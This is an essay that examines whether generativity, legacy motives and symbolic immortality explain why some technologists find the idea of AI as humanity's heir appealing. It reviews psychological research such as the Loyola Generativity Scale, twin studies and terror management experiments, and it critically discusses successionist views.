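# Legacy motives, generativity and symbolic immortality in attitudes toward AI heirs

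## AI as humanity's heir, and the motives said to make the idea attractive

Some people who build or write about artificial intelligence describe future AI systems as humanity's children or rightful heirs. This descendant framing competes with the more familiar pictures of AI as a tool or a rival. It goes back at least to 1987, when the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). Some who adopt the framing go further and endorse successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main holder of the future.

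Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards), holds a mild version of the idea that AI is humanity's heir. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession to digital intelligence, or to augmented humans, inevitable. He said people can choose how to regard it. They can say that AIs "are our offspring and we should be proud of them", or say that AIs are not us and be horrified. Sutton encourages pride. But his argument for inevitability, roughly that researchers will build superhuman intelligence and that the most intelligent things around end up with the power, gives no reason to prefer pride to horror, since a person can hate what they think is inevitable. So if pride appeals to Sutton and others, it must be for some reason other than the forecast.

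One possible explanation for the appeal of AI as humanity's heir is a group of motives that psychologists studied long before chatbots existed. Parents, teachers, donors and artists put effort into things whose results they will not live to see. Psychologists attribute this to generativity (care for the next generation), the wish to leave a legacy, and the wish to live on symbolically after death. Perhaps an AI that carries on human projects attracts technologists for the same reasons that a pupil attracts a teacher.

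### Beside living people, or after them

An AI heir is an AI system that people regard as carrying on human projects, values or culture. It could do this alongside living people or after humanity has ended, and the motives for wanting one depend largely on which of these a speaker has in mind.

An AI heir may exist *beside living people*, when individuals die as they always have and others remain. For example, *Generative Horcrux* (2026) proposes a design workshop in which participants bring an object that matters to them, write their own epitaph, and design an AI agent to carry their presence forward after death. Such an agent is a carrier, meaning whatever a person relies on to take something of theirs past their death. It would have the same audience as a diary or a portrait. On a larger scale, an AI might continue a research programme after the founders die, for the benefit of later humans.

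Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher at a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive. He reasoned that the human spirit will in some sense live on because AIs have learned from human text.

People easily conflate AI that carries on human work while humanity survives with AI that preserves something after humanity is gone. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments that people make about AI risk, some speakers expect AI and biological life to coexist, while others value machines that could take human knowledge and DNA into space, so that something survives even if humanity on Earth ends. Either view can be described as "AI preserves our legacy", but a woman who would be glad for an AI to finish her book has not thereby accepted human extinction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why the idea spreads,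 similarly criticizes successionists for defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then proceeding as if they had shown that whatever succession comes along will be good.

Two positions do not fit neatly under the idea of an attractive AI heir. In the first, humans survive but lose control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer who expects people to live permanently under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one. That AI would be an heir alongside living people, but successionism still covers the case because the AI would control the future. The second position is resignation to such an outcome. The developer also said that this was not his preferred outcome, and if someone is merely resigned, there is no attraction for a motive to explain.

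The idea of AI as an heir also fits poorly with people who want to be the successors themselves. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many in Silicon Valley who want our biological species to give way reject a separate AI successor. They want to become posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. This is a wish for literal immortality, and people who expect to survive in this way don't need an heir.

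### Three motives

Generativity is an adult's concern for establishing, guiding and benefiting the next generation. A chemistry teacher who stays late to explain a reaction will probably never learn what her pupils do at fifty, but if they remember the chemistry, she has got most of what she wanted, even if they forget her name. The psychologist Erik Erikson coined the term and placed the concern mainly in midlife, although *Generativity across adulthood* cites findings that it already appears in young adults.

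The legacy motive is the wish to have a lasting, usually positive, effect on people who will live after one's death, as when a donor pays for a hospital wing. Fox, Tost and Wade-Benzoni (2010), in *The Legacy Motive*, define a legacy as an enduring meaning that is attached to a person's identity and shown in their effect on others beyond the lifespan. By this definition, the wing must be the donor's own doing to count as her legacy. They quote a psychoanalyst to Wall Street financiers who saw in such buildings "one man after another trying to conquer his mortality". This is a harsh view of donors in general, and it combines two wishes that Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation…*, measure separately: the wish to make a real difference and the wish to be remembered well by future generations. An anonymous donor can want to make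 a difference without wanting to be remembered for it.

Symbolic immortality is the sense that something of oneself continues after death through children, works, groups, nature or ideas. A novelist may feel that her way of seeing things will live on in her readers. She does not expect to be there herself, unlike customers of the projects described in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality* (Metzinger, 2017), such as the efforts to lengthen life that Google's founders have backed. Terror management theory holds that people cling to cultural worldviews and self-esteem partly to control the fear of death. According to this theory, the novelist's feeling protects her from that fear.

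The motives overlap a good deal, and researchers distinguish them in different ways. Fox and colleagues combine all three in one definition, describing the legacy motive as the motive to act generatively in order to feel symbolically immortal. Wang, Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Who Believes in the Species?*, examined how people's answers cluster on the Loyola Generativity Scale, the standard questionnaire for generative concern. Among 1,570 Australians, the answers fell into three groups: aiding the next generation, maintaining the world, and symbolic immortality through a legacy. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, but a model with a single underlying trait fitted the answers poorly. The same pattern appeared among 311 people in Britain. The wish for a legacy is therefore closely related to care for the young, but a person can have more of one than of the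 other.

A thought experiment helps to separate concern for recipients from the desire for self-extension. Suppose another teacher explains the reaction just as well, another donor pays for the wing, and another novelist writes the book. The first teacher, who cares about her pupils, still gets what she wanted, but the first donor and novelist do not. Real teachers have more mixed motives. Newton, Herr and colleagues (2014), in *Selfless or Selfish?*, point out that some theories of generativity include self-involvement, in particular a drive for symbolic immortality. Still, the difference matters for an AI heir, because someone who cares about recipients will want to know who benefits, while someone who cares about self-extension will want to know how much of themselves the machine preserves.

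### What has to hold for the motives to explain the appeal

It is easy to tell a plausible story in which an engineer without much hope of heaven builds a mind to outlast him. For the story to be an explanation, three things must be true:

1. The motive exists and moves people: it changes what they do, and not only how they fill in questionnaires.
2. An AI could serve the motive.
3. The motive does move the people in question, namely the technologists who find the idea attractive.

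Most of the psychological research concerns whether these motives exist and influence people. It includes surveys with the Loyola scale, experiments that remind people of death, and studies of how people divide money or resources between themselves and those who come later. In one experiment, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, some participants read about an airline passenger's death in a freak accident and then chose how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize to give to charity. They gave more to a charity that would help needy people in the future than to one that would help needy people now, but the experiment did not test giving to AI.

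We can partly answer whether an AI could satisfy these motives by reasoning about what a teacher, a donor or a novelist needs from whatever carries on their legacy. Studies that relate thoughts of death or lasting influence to attitudes toward machines add some direct evidence. A person's sincere feeling that an AI carries on what they care about is enough to explain the attraction, even if the feeling is mistaken.

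The evidence for technologists' motives is mainly what they say about themselves, and people are not always good judges of their own motives. There are also other explanations for the idea's appeal. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that developers who keep building AI despite knowing the arguments for its dangers feel a painful tension, and that a story in which AI is our child and the developer is a hero relieves it. If this is right, people with no unusual interest in children or posterity could start calling AI our child.

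The three conditions are independent, and good evidence for one lends little support to the others. Researchers typically recruit ordinary adults online, few of whom build AI. A strong motive may also push people in an unexpected direction. Someone who cares intensely about the next generation may therefore be appalled at the thought of there not being one. The same essay makes a version of this point when it objects that most humans want their *children* to inherit the future. Even if all three conditions hold for some motive, it could still be a minor cause compared with the others.

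### Reading the studies

A few terms from research methods come up wherever psychologists test these claims.

A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two measurements go together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Zha and colleagues gave 505 people in China a questionnaire on legacy motivation and let them donate any part of a 10-yuan fee. Motivation and donation correlated at r = 0.24. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, here about 6 per cent, so a person's legacy score is related to their donation but predicts it poorly. By comparison, the three groups of answers in Wang and colleagues' Australian sample correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.67.

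A correlation alone doesn't show what causes what. Kind people might both care about their legacy and give more money, without either causing the other. An experiment can test for causation by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group. *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) reports both kinds of study. The first found a correlation between legacy motives and environmental donations among 245 Americans. The second randomly split another 312 into two groups and had one group write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay writers gave an average of $3.34 of their bonus to an environmental charity, and the others gave $2.31.

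Researchers convert such results into an *effect size* to compare them across studies. Both r and d are effect sizes. The second, d, suits differences between groups and is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here the gap is $1.03 and the standard deviation is about $3.03, so d = 0.34. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.34 would mean that a randomly chosen essay writer gave more than a randomly chosen non-writer about 60 per cent of the time.

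Although the experiment was randomised, it does not show which part of the essay task increased donations. The comparison group wrote nothing, so the effort of writing, or of thinking well of oneself, might have contributed to the effect. The instructions also invited people to think about skills they would teach others, which is generativity, although Zaval and colleagues had deliberately kept generative items out of their legacy questionnaire. When they tested whether stronger legacy motives accounted for the larger donations, the result was not statistically significant.

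*Preregistration* means that researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they collect the data. Without it, they can try several outcomes and several ways of excluding participants, and report the combination that worked, often without meaning to mislead.

*Publication bias* arises because researchers submit, and journals accept, positive findings more readily than null ones. By convention, a finding counts as positive, or "statistically significant", if a result at least as large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. Suppose the true effect of some reminder of death is d = 0.2, and many laboratories test it with 30 people in each group. With groups this small, a result must reach about d = 0.5 to be significant. If only the significant results are published, every published study will overstate the effect at least twofold,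 and the studies will seem to confirm one another. Researchers who pool studies on a topic look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.

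## Generativity: caring for the next generation and leaving it something

Erik Erikson set out his idea of generativity in *Childhood and Society* (1950), which divides personality development from infancy to old age into eight stages, each with its own conflict. Adolescents have to work out who they are, and young adults have to learn to live closely with someone else. In the seventh and longest stage, adults either develop a concern for "establishing and guiding the next generation" or stagnate, taking little interest in anyone beyond themselves and the people closest to them. In old age they ask whether they have lived well.

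Erikson regarded parenthood as the main form of generativity, but not the only one. According to *Erikson's Generativity vs. Stagnation*, by Lally, Valentine-French and Ramoo, he included procreativity, productivity and creativity, which bring new beings, products and ideas into the world. In a passage that the psychologist Ed de St. Aubin (1993) quotes in *A validation of a measure of generativity and an empirical exploration*, Erikson rejected the narrower term "parental sense" because the same drive can go into "works, plans, and ideas". But such works had to help secure the life of the next generation, or at least look ahead to generations yet to come. An architect who designs a school with its future pupils in mind meets this condition, but one who designs it only for the fee does not.

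### Kotre's four types

In his 1984 book *Outliving the Self*, the psychologist John Kotre argued that Erikson had failed to separate the kinds of generativity and had overlooked the harm it can do. Kotre defined generativity as a desire to put "one's substance" into "forms of life and work that will outlive the self". Erikson had defined it by whom it serves, so a man who builds a monument to himself with no thought for other people could be generative in Kotre's sense but hardly in Erikson's.

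Kotre (1998) describes four types of generativity in *The Generative Way of Life*. Biological generativity is conceiving, bearing and nursing children. Parental generativity is raising them and introducing them to a family's way of life. Technical generativity is teaching skills, from woodwork to surgery, and cultural generativity is creating, renewing or preserving a system of meaning, such as a religion or a science. One person can do several at once. For example, a violin teacher passes on technique when she corrects a pupil's bowing and culture when she explains why music is worth devoting a life to.

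Kotre also distinguished two ways of being generative at each level. In the agentic way, people seek to expand, assert and protect themselves, and they see their offspring as extensions of their own being. In the communal way, they see themselves as a small part of a larger whole and put its good above their own. De St. Aubin's thesis reproduces Kotre's examples, which are roughly as follows.

| Type | Agentic form | Communal form |
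|---|---|---|
| Biological | Wanting a pregnancy to prove one's virility or womanhood | Wanting a pregnancy in order to care for a child |
| Parental | Moulding the child in one's own image | Letting the child develop in its own way |
| Technical | Teaching pupils to do it "my way" | Teaching pupils to do it the right way, as far as they can |
| Cultural | Leading a cult and drawing the followers' veneration to oneself | Giving up a career for a cause |

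In his 1985 account, the psychologist Dan McAdams instead treated agency and communion as two steps of one process. A person first makes something that extends the self, such as a child, a building or a plan for sharing cars, and then offers it to others as a gift. By this account the cult leader has stopped halfway, since he never gives anything away, whereas in Kotre's table he is generative in a bad way. In a 1998 lecture, Kotre came closer to McAdams's view, calling generativity "creativity that lasts" and saying that someone who starts a business has been creative but is not generative until they pass it on to successors.

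### From desire to action in seven features

In 1992, McAdams and de St. Aubin published a fuller model that breaks generativity into seven features. A fifty-year-old carpenter wondering whether to take on an apprentice can illustrate them.

*Cultural demand* and *inner desire* motivate generativity. Cultural demand is the pressure people feel from their society to take responsibility for the young or keep its traditions going, and the opportunities it gives them to do so. The carpenter's trade expects experienced members to train newcomers, and a local college will pay part of the wage. Inner desire has an agentic and a communal part. The agentic part is the wish not to die, or at least to achieve symbolic immortality, an idea the psychiatrist Robert Lifton developed separately. The carpenter would like his way of cutting a joint to outlast him. The communal part is the need to be needed.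 The carpenter's children have left home, and he misses having someone rely on him.

One apprentice usually satisfies both the carpenter's wish to be needed and his wish for his joint to outlast him, so we cannot tell from his behaviour which wish motivated him. If the apprentice later drops his joint for a better one, only the first wish is satisfied, because she needed him but nobody will use his joint after he dies.

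Demand and desire produce *concern*, a conscious interest in doing something for the next generation. To turn concern into *commitment*, meaning goals and decisions, people also need a *belief in the species*, the conviction that the human enterprise is worthwhile. The phrase comes from Erikson, who thought that people without this faith were liable to stagnate. De St. Aubin compares the belief to a superconductor, because people who trust their fellow humans readily do what their culture expects of them, thinking their community deserves the gift. A carpenter who thinks the young are hopeless and the world is finished may care about his trade as much as anyone and still see no point in advertising for an apprentice.

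Commitment leads to *action*, which can mean creating something, maintaining something good from the past, or offering either of these to others. The last feature is *narration*, the story people tell themselves about their efforts and what will come of them. In *Narrating the Generative Life*, McAdams and Guo (2015) analysed long interviews with adults in late midlife. The highly generative ones were more likely to tell their lives as stories of redemption, in which the hero enjoys an early advantage, notices the suffering of others and forms clear moral convictions. This doesn't establish whether such stories make people generative or generative people look back on their lives more favourably.

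Belief in the species is the feature closest to successionism. People who have lost this belief may still feel both desires and the pressure of cultural demands, but think no human recipient deserves the gift. Erikson would expect them to stagnate. They might also look for another kind of heir, but this is speculation, and the model has no step for it. The order of the steps is also mostly theoretical. De St. Aubin measured only concern, action and narration, and listed the exact relation between the seven features as an open question.

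### Measuring generative concern

The Loyola Generativity Scale measures concern. McAdams and de St. Aubin built it because earlier questionnaires did not isolate generativity: people who scored high on it also scored high on the scales for Erikson's other stages. They derived a pool of items from the theory. They then kept 20 that agreed with existing generativity scales but were largely unrelated to the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Respondents rate how often each statement applies to them, from 0 for never to 3 for very often. The statements include:

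- "I try to pass along the knowledge I have gained through my experiences."
- "I have a responsibility to improve the neighborhood in which I live."
- "I do not feel that other people need me." (Researchers reverse the score for negative items like this one.)
- "I think that I will be remembered for a long time after I die."

In the first samples, 149 adults and 165 students, people's answers to the different items agreed well, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 on a measure that normally runs from 0 to 1. De St. Aubin then gave the scale to 79 adults aged 25 to 74. When 71 of them filled it in again three weeks later, their two scores correlated at r = 0.73, so the scale measures something more stable than a passing mood.

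De St. Aubin also checked whether people who score high on generative concern do more for others. He gave the participants a list of 65 acts and asked how often they had done each in the previous two months. He classed 49 of the acts as generative, such as teaching someone a skill, reading a story to a child or giving blood, and 16 as unrelated, such as starting a diet or going to a concert. Scores on the scale correlated with the generative acts at 0.59 (about 35 per cent of the variation) and with the unrelated acts at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. High scorers were therefore not just busier in general. De St. Aubin cites a study of 350 parents of Chicago schoolchildren, in which generative concern predicted parents' involvement in their children's schools after the researcher controlled for race, income and the child's age.

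This is reasonable evidence that generative concern goes together with what people do, but the participants reported their own acts, and most were parents of students who earned course credit for recruiting them. The research also didn't vary concern experimentally, so it can't show whether concern leads people to teach, teaching a lot leads people to think of themselves as concerned, or both.

The participants' life stories make it less clear what the scale measures. De St. Aubin asked them to describe five episodes from their lives, including a high point, a low point and an imagined future event. Two coders counted the generative themes without seeing the participants' other scores. The total correlated with the scale at 0.40, but of the five themes, only offering something to others had a significant correlation on its own (0.31). Purposeful contact with younger people correlated with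 the scale at just 0.10, and leaving something that will outlive oneself at 0.21. These weak results prove little, because the sample was small and included few mentions of leaving something behind.

Still, the wording of the scale makes them unsurprising. Only one of the 20 items, about willingness to adopt, mentions children, and only three concern what happens after one's death. A busy, popular person who gives good advice could score high without thinking much about future generations. In the same sample, the scale correlated at about 0.5 with both extraversion and openness to experience, and at only 0.22 with agreeableness.

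### One trait or three?

If the 20 items measure several different things, a single total can hide the wish that matters for an AI heir. McAdams and de St. Aubin found that the answers fell into two groups, one for the positively worded statements and one for the negatively worded ones. They attributed the split to the wording and continued to treat generativity as one trait.

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on their sample of 1,570 Australians, whose average age was about 29. They compared models in which one, two or three underlying traits, or factors, produce the answers. Each model predicts how strongly every pair of answers should correlate, and researchers compare these predictions with the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), which should exceed 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be 0.06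 or less.

| Model | TLI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.678 | 0.072 |
| Two factors | 0.819 | 0.054 |
| Three factors | 0.885 | 0.044 |
| Three factors, after adjustments | 0.933 | 0.035 |
| The adjusted model among 311 people in Britain | 0.946 | 0.041 |

A single-factor model failed on both measures. In that model, a person's overall score should predict both how much they try to teach others and how much they expect their work to survive them, and the answers did not follow that pattern closely enough. The three-factor model puts items about passing on knowledge and giving advice under *aiding the next generation*, items about contributing to one's neighbourhood and to others under *maintaining the world*, and "I feel as though my contributions will exist after I die" under *symbolic immortality through a legacy*.

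Wang and colleagues reached the adjusted model by removing 20 links between factors and items that contributed almost nothing and letting three pairs of items correlate directly, which the theory had not predicted. Adjustments made after seeing the data can fit the quirks of one sample. The British result is more convincing because the same model fitted new people from another country about as well, although its TLI still fell just short of the 0.95 standard.

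The legacy factor is the clearest of the three. Maintaining the world is more doubtful because most of its items are worded negatively, such as "I feel as though I have done nothing of worth to contribute to others". The same pattern made McAdams and de St. Aubin suspect that the items grouped together because of their wording. Wang and colleagues reply that the factor also includes two positive items. In the British sample, however, the negative item "I feel that I have done nothing that will survive after I die" was associated with both legacy and maintaining the world. This could be because of its meaning, as Wang and colleagues think, or because of its negative wording. They also advise dropping two items that hardly fit any factor, one about volunteering for charity and one about society's duty to homeless people, which probably reflects political views.

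In Britain the correlations between the factors included 0.59 and 0.77, somewhat higher than most of those in Australia. Because the factors are so highly correlated, the disagreement over whether they are one trait or three is partly a matter of degree.

Wang and colleagues then studied where the differences between people come from, using 478 pairs of Australian twins who had both completed the scale and 416 pairs in which only one had. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share half on average. A is the share of the variation that comes from genes, and C is the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common, such as their parents' income. The correlation between identical twins should then be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be ½A + C. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A.

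The identical twins' correlations on each factor were about twice as high as the fraternal twins', which leaves almost nothing for shared surroundings to explain. Wang and colleagues' model fit almost as well without shared surroundings, but significantly worse without genes. One genetic influence was common to all three factors, and each factor also had genetic influences of its own. Experiences that twins do not share also mattered a good deal, though this category includes measurement error.

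*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* (Fassbender, Wiebe and Bates, 2019), an earlier American study of 851 twin pairs, used only six items and could not separate the effects of genes from those of family life. The Australian result suggests that the wish for a legacy comes partly from temperament and not only from upbringing. But parents' influence can be counted as genetic if the way they bring up children depends on their genes. A study of young adults in one country also cannot show how much a culture raises or lowers everyone's concern for legacy.

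### Age and parenthood

The best test of Erikson's claim about midlife follows the same people as they age, because comparing forty-year-olds with seventy-year-olds also compares two generations with different upbringings. *Stability and change in generative concern* (Einolf, 2014) used a national survey of 1,482 American adults, taken in 1995 and again in 2005. Their generative concern scores in the two years correlated at 0.61, not far below the correlation de St. Aubin found over three weeks. Someone who was more concerned than their peers at 35 was therefore likely to be so at 45.

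Average scores changed little, with a small peak in midlife. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average for men who were in their late twenties in 1995 rose from 2.64 to 2.81 (d = 0.28), while the average for women of the same age did not rise. The average for people in their sixties fell from 2.78 to 2.66 (d = 0.24). In *Generativity Development Across Adulthood*, Nelson and Bergeman (2020) combined overlapping records of 876 people aged 37 to 96 to trace generativity over a longer span. It was highest in early midlife, dipped slightly, stayed level from 47 to 77, and then dropped sharply.

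There is little reason to expect people to become suddenly interested in posterity at forty. *Generativity across adulthood* reviews studies which found that people entering adulthood care about community and the environment about as much as middle-aged people do. Kotre had also dropped the idea of a midlife stage by 1998. *Generativity, ego integrity and the attainment of aging well* (Villar and Zacarés, 2024) describes generativity as a lifelong concern whose forms change. Parents whose children have left home, for example, may turn to grandchildren, volunteering or younger colleagues. The paper also describes Carmen, a retired teacher who published a book about her unhappy marriage at 85 so that other women would not repeat her mistakes.

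The concept of generativity has drawn two criticisms. Generative activities usually require health, education and useful contacts, so an ideal of generative old age can make poor or disabled people look like failures. Psychologists also tend to treat generativity as a personal resource, though people depend on institutions and social networks to express it. This affects how we read scores on the Loyola scale, because a successful engineer can agree more easily than a cleaner who cares just as much about the young that others would credit them with "unique contributions to society".

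Parenthood matters less to generativity than Erikson's account suggests. Among the 80 people in Einolf's sample who had their first child between the two surveys, the average generativity score went from 2.76 to 2.77. People with high scores in 1995 were also no more likely to have become parents ten years later. With only 80 new parents, Einolf could have missed a modest effect, and McAdams and de St. Aubin had earlier found that fathers scored higher than childless men, though they found no such difference among women. Other research that Einolf cites links the scale to how much time parents spend with their children and whether they see themselves as role models, so raising children may matter more than having them.

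These results neither support nor refute the idea that childless people must have an unusually strong need for some other outlet, such as an invention. The survey used a six-item version of the scale that omits every statement about lasting after death and refers to "others" without saying that they are young. Einolf suggests that a separate legacy factor, if one exists, might change differently with age. Wang and colleagues later found such a factor, but not in people followed for decades.

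### When the heir has to be a copy

Erikson mostly wrote about generativity as a virtue. He thought that excessive self-love leads to its opposite, stagnation. Kotre thought that self-love could be generative too. He saw generativity as an impulse that people can turn to vice as well as virtue, and thought that what they leave behind may be destructive. In the agentic form of parenthood, a father who wants a son in his own image does invest himself in the next generation, but he can't see the boy as someone with plans of his own.

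Kotre's example from the arts is Martha Graham, a founder of modern dance. For many years Graham let no one else perform her favourite roles or film them. Kotre says that she could not imagine her creations in another person's body and preferred them to die when she did. She kept dancing until she was 74, designing parts that were easier on an ageing body, while members of her company demanded the right to perform without her. She identified with her work so completely that handing it over felt like the end of who she was. Her case is awkward for any theory in which the wish to outlive oneself leads people to give things to their successors.

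Kotre interviewed Herb Robinson, whose father, a preacher, is the opposite case. At 19 Herb announced that he would become a minister because people said he looked, talked and sang like one. His father told him this was no reason and sent him away. Herb came back nine years later and did become a minister, with his own views on women's dress in church and on investing church money. His father, by then 67, said that Herb would be the greater of the two.

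Even people who let go of what they created may dislike what it becomes. Kotre retells Erikson's account of Martin Luther, whose followers destroyed sacred images and banned music from church, neither of which he had wanted. When peasants took up his call to rebellion, he turned against them. Erikson wrote that Luther "could hardly recognize what he had generated".

Some of the most generative people in Kotre's interviews refused to pass on part of what they inherited. He calls them intergenerational buffers. One mother ended a tradition of abusive childrearing in her family, and a physician declined to perform the questionable operations on women that were customary in his field. Buffers need to judge which parts of their inheritance are worth keeping. Kotre admits that people disagree about this, so one person may think a buffer is preventing harm while another thinks the buffer is causing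 it.

Psychologists have described harmful generativity much more than they have measured it. In 1993, de St. Aubin listed it first among four subjects that needed more research, and included in it the ways families hand down their pathologies. The Loyola scale measures it poorly. A cult leader could honestly agree that he has important skills which he tries to teach others, that people come to him for advice, and that he will be remembered for a long time. The negative item "In general, my actions do not have a positive effect on others" would not identify him, because it relies on his own judgment of his effect on others.

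## Symbolic immortality: living on through children, works and groups

Ernest Becker, a cultural anthropologist, thought that the wish to outlast death lay behind most of human culture. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), he argued that people can think about history and the stars as if they stood outside nature, yet they know that their bodies will rot like any other animal's. Nobody could function while fully aware of this, so every culture gives its members ways to be heroes, people who matter to something that does not die. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades must believe that this is "truly heroic, timeless, and supremely meaningful", in Becker's words, quoted in the Christian Research Institute's *Symbolic Immortality Projects Can’t Save You*. Most people find less dangerous ways to be heroes, such as raising decent children or building up a family firm.

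Becker at first explained these efforts by the need for self-esteem. He corrected this in his last book, as Scott (2019) recounts in *Awareness and Athanasia*, arguing that people want self-esteem because it makes them feel they have earned a share in something lasting. He blamed much human cruelty on this need to feel part of something lasting, since people who rely entirely on one account of what lasts feel threatened by those who live happily by another.

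Becker considered a project that promises immortality a necessary lie. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought that people need to feel connected with what came before them and what will come after, and that this feeling is healthy. Becker would say that an engineer who takes comfort in having built a mind that will outlast him is deceiving himself about death. Lifton's view implies that the engineer has an ordinary human need, and that we should ask whether the machine can meet it.

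### Lifton's five modes

In *The Broken Connection* (1979), Lifton described five modes of symbolic immortality:

- In the *biological* mode, people live on through their descendants. A grandmother who recognises her own stubbornness in a toddler has this feeling. Lifton extended it to larger groups that people regard as a kind of family, such as a nation.
- In the *theological* mode, people overcome death through faith. They may expect an afterlife, or, like some monks, seek a spiritual state over which death has no power.
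- In the *creative* mode, people live on through their works and their influence. A surgeon does so when her trainees teach her technique to trainees of their own.
- In the *natural* mode, people feel part of a natural world that will go on without them, like a farmer who wants his ashes scattered under his grandfather's trees.
- In the *experiential* mode, people become so absorbed in something, such as dancing, climbing or prayer, that time and death seem to disappear.

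The experiential mode leaves nothing behind, but Lifton thought the other four modes depended on it, because a child or a book gives a sense of living on only to someone who can feel it. An AI trained on human writing would belong mainly to the creative mode, although technologists who call it our child are using the language of the biological mode.

Lifton also thought that merely knowing about nuclear weapons weakens people's confidence in these modes, because a nuclear war could destroy children, works and much of nature at once. He thought some people responded by embracing the bomb, an attitude he called *nuclearism*. They looked to it for safety and even a kind of salvation, and by identifying with its power they recovered the sense of belonging to something that death could not end. One of his examples was William Laurence, the reporter the Manhattan Project hired to chronicle its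 work, who compared the first atomic test to the Creation.

If Lifton is right, people can look to a technology for symbolic immortality even when it endangers everything else they hope to leave behind. The same could be true of an AI that might replace humanity, but his evidence was his own interpretation of what a few people said and wrote. Other scientists who worked on the same bomb were appalled by it. An AI, unlike a bomb, might also carry something of its makers into the future, so a person attached to AI could have a simpler motive than Lifton's nuclearists did.

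### How terror management theory works

In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's argument into terror management theory (TMT), which they could test in a laboratory. Take a bridge engineer who drives past a funeral:

1. Like every animal, she has a strong drive to stay alive. Unlike other animals, she knows she will fail, and this knowledge could terrify her.
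2. While the thought of death is conscious, she pushes it away. She tells herself that she is young and healthy, or turns on the radio.
3. The thought leaves her mind but remains easy to trigger.
4. Later, without noticing any connection, she holds more tightly to whatever makes her life seem valuable. A colleague's joke about her country annoys her more than usual, and she feels prouder of her bridge.
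5. These feelings keep the fear down, because her country and her bridge will still be there when she is not.

Step 5 works only if she believes that the thing will last and that she matters in it. A worldview, meaning her culture's shared picture of what is real and worthwhile, provides the thing that lasts. Self-esteem is her sense that she lives up to that worldview's standards and so deserves a place in it. Someone who feels worthless to her nation gets little comfort from believing it will last.

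In the standard experiment, participants write about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what will happen to them as they die. A comparison group answers the same questions about something else, often dental pain. Everyone then fills in unrelated questionnaires. *From the Grave to the Cradle* (Wisman and Goldenberg, 2005) explains that this delay is needed because the symbolic defences appear only once people have stopped consciously thinking about death.

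Scott's thesis sets out three main predictions and an early test of each. One is that reminders of death should make people defend their worldview and seek self-esteem. In one study, judges reminded of death set bail for a woman accused of prostitution more than nine times higher, on average, than other judges did.

Conversely, an attack on a worldview should bring death to mind. Researchers measure this by asking people to complete word fragments such as "D E _ _", which can become "dead" or "deer". Canadians who identified strongly with their country produced more death-related words after reading an article that mocked hockey, universal healthcare and poutine than after a similar article about Australia, even though the first article did not suggest that Canada was about to disappear.

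Self-esteem should also protect people from anxiety. Participants who received mildly positive feedback on their personality felt very anxious after watching a film with graphic images of death. Those who received very positive feedback felt no more anxious than people who watched a neutral film.

Scott points out that all three results could occur even if nobody cared about living on, because self-esteem might simply calm anxiety of every kind. Some surveys offer evidence on this point. The psychologists Victor Florian and Mario Mikulincer found that people with a stronger sense of symbolic immortality feared death less and, after being reminded of it, punished wrongdoers less harshly. *Self-esteem and immortality* reports that among 7,404 American students in seven samples, those with higher self-esteem believed more strongly that others would remember them after their death. These are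 correlations, and confident people may simply expect good things, including being remembered.

Horner, Sielaff and Greenberg (2022) found that autonomy, the sense of directing one's own life, is also associated with belief in one's symbolic immortality. They then had 117 people read about someone whose life was either self-directed or controlled by others. Readers thought the self-directed person would live on more. People therefore seem to expect a self-directed life to leave more behind, which fits the definition of a legacy as something attached to one's identity.

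Experiments on particular carriers, such as children or groups, more directly test the wish to live on through them. The results below are reported as published, and the next section evaluates the method most of them use.

### Children

Wisman and Goldenberg asked Dutch students, average age 21, how many children they would like to have, in fantasy and in reality, and averaged the two answers. The comparison group wrote about watching television in the first experiment and about a visit to the dentist in the second and third.

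| Average number of children wanted | Men, comparison topic | Men, own death | Women, comparison topic | Women, own death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (76 students) | 2.00 | 2.78 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Experiment 2 (76 students) | 2.13 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Experiment 3 (127 students) | 1.91 | 2.85 | 2.42 | 2.03 |

In each experiment, the men who had thought about death wanted nearly one more child than the other men. The gap in the first experiment had a d of about 0.9, which is very large for an effect of two short writing tasks, and there were 20 men in each group. The gap in the second narrowly missed statistical significance. The women wanted slightly fewer children after thinking about death, but the difference was not significant.

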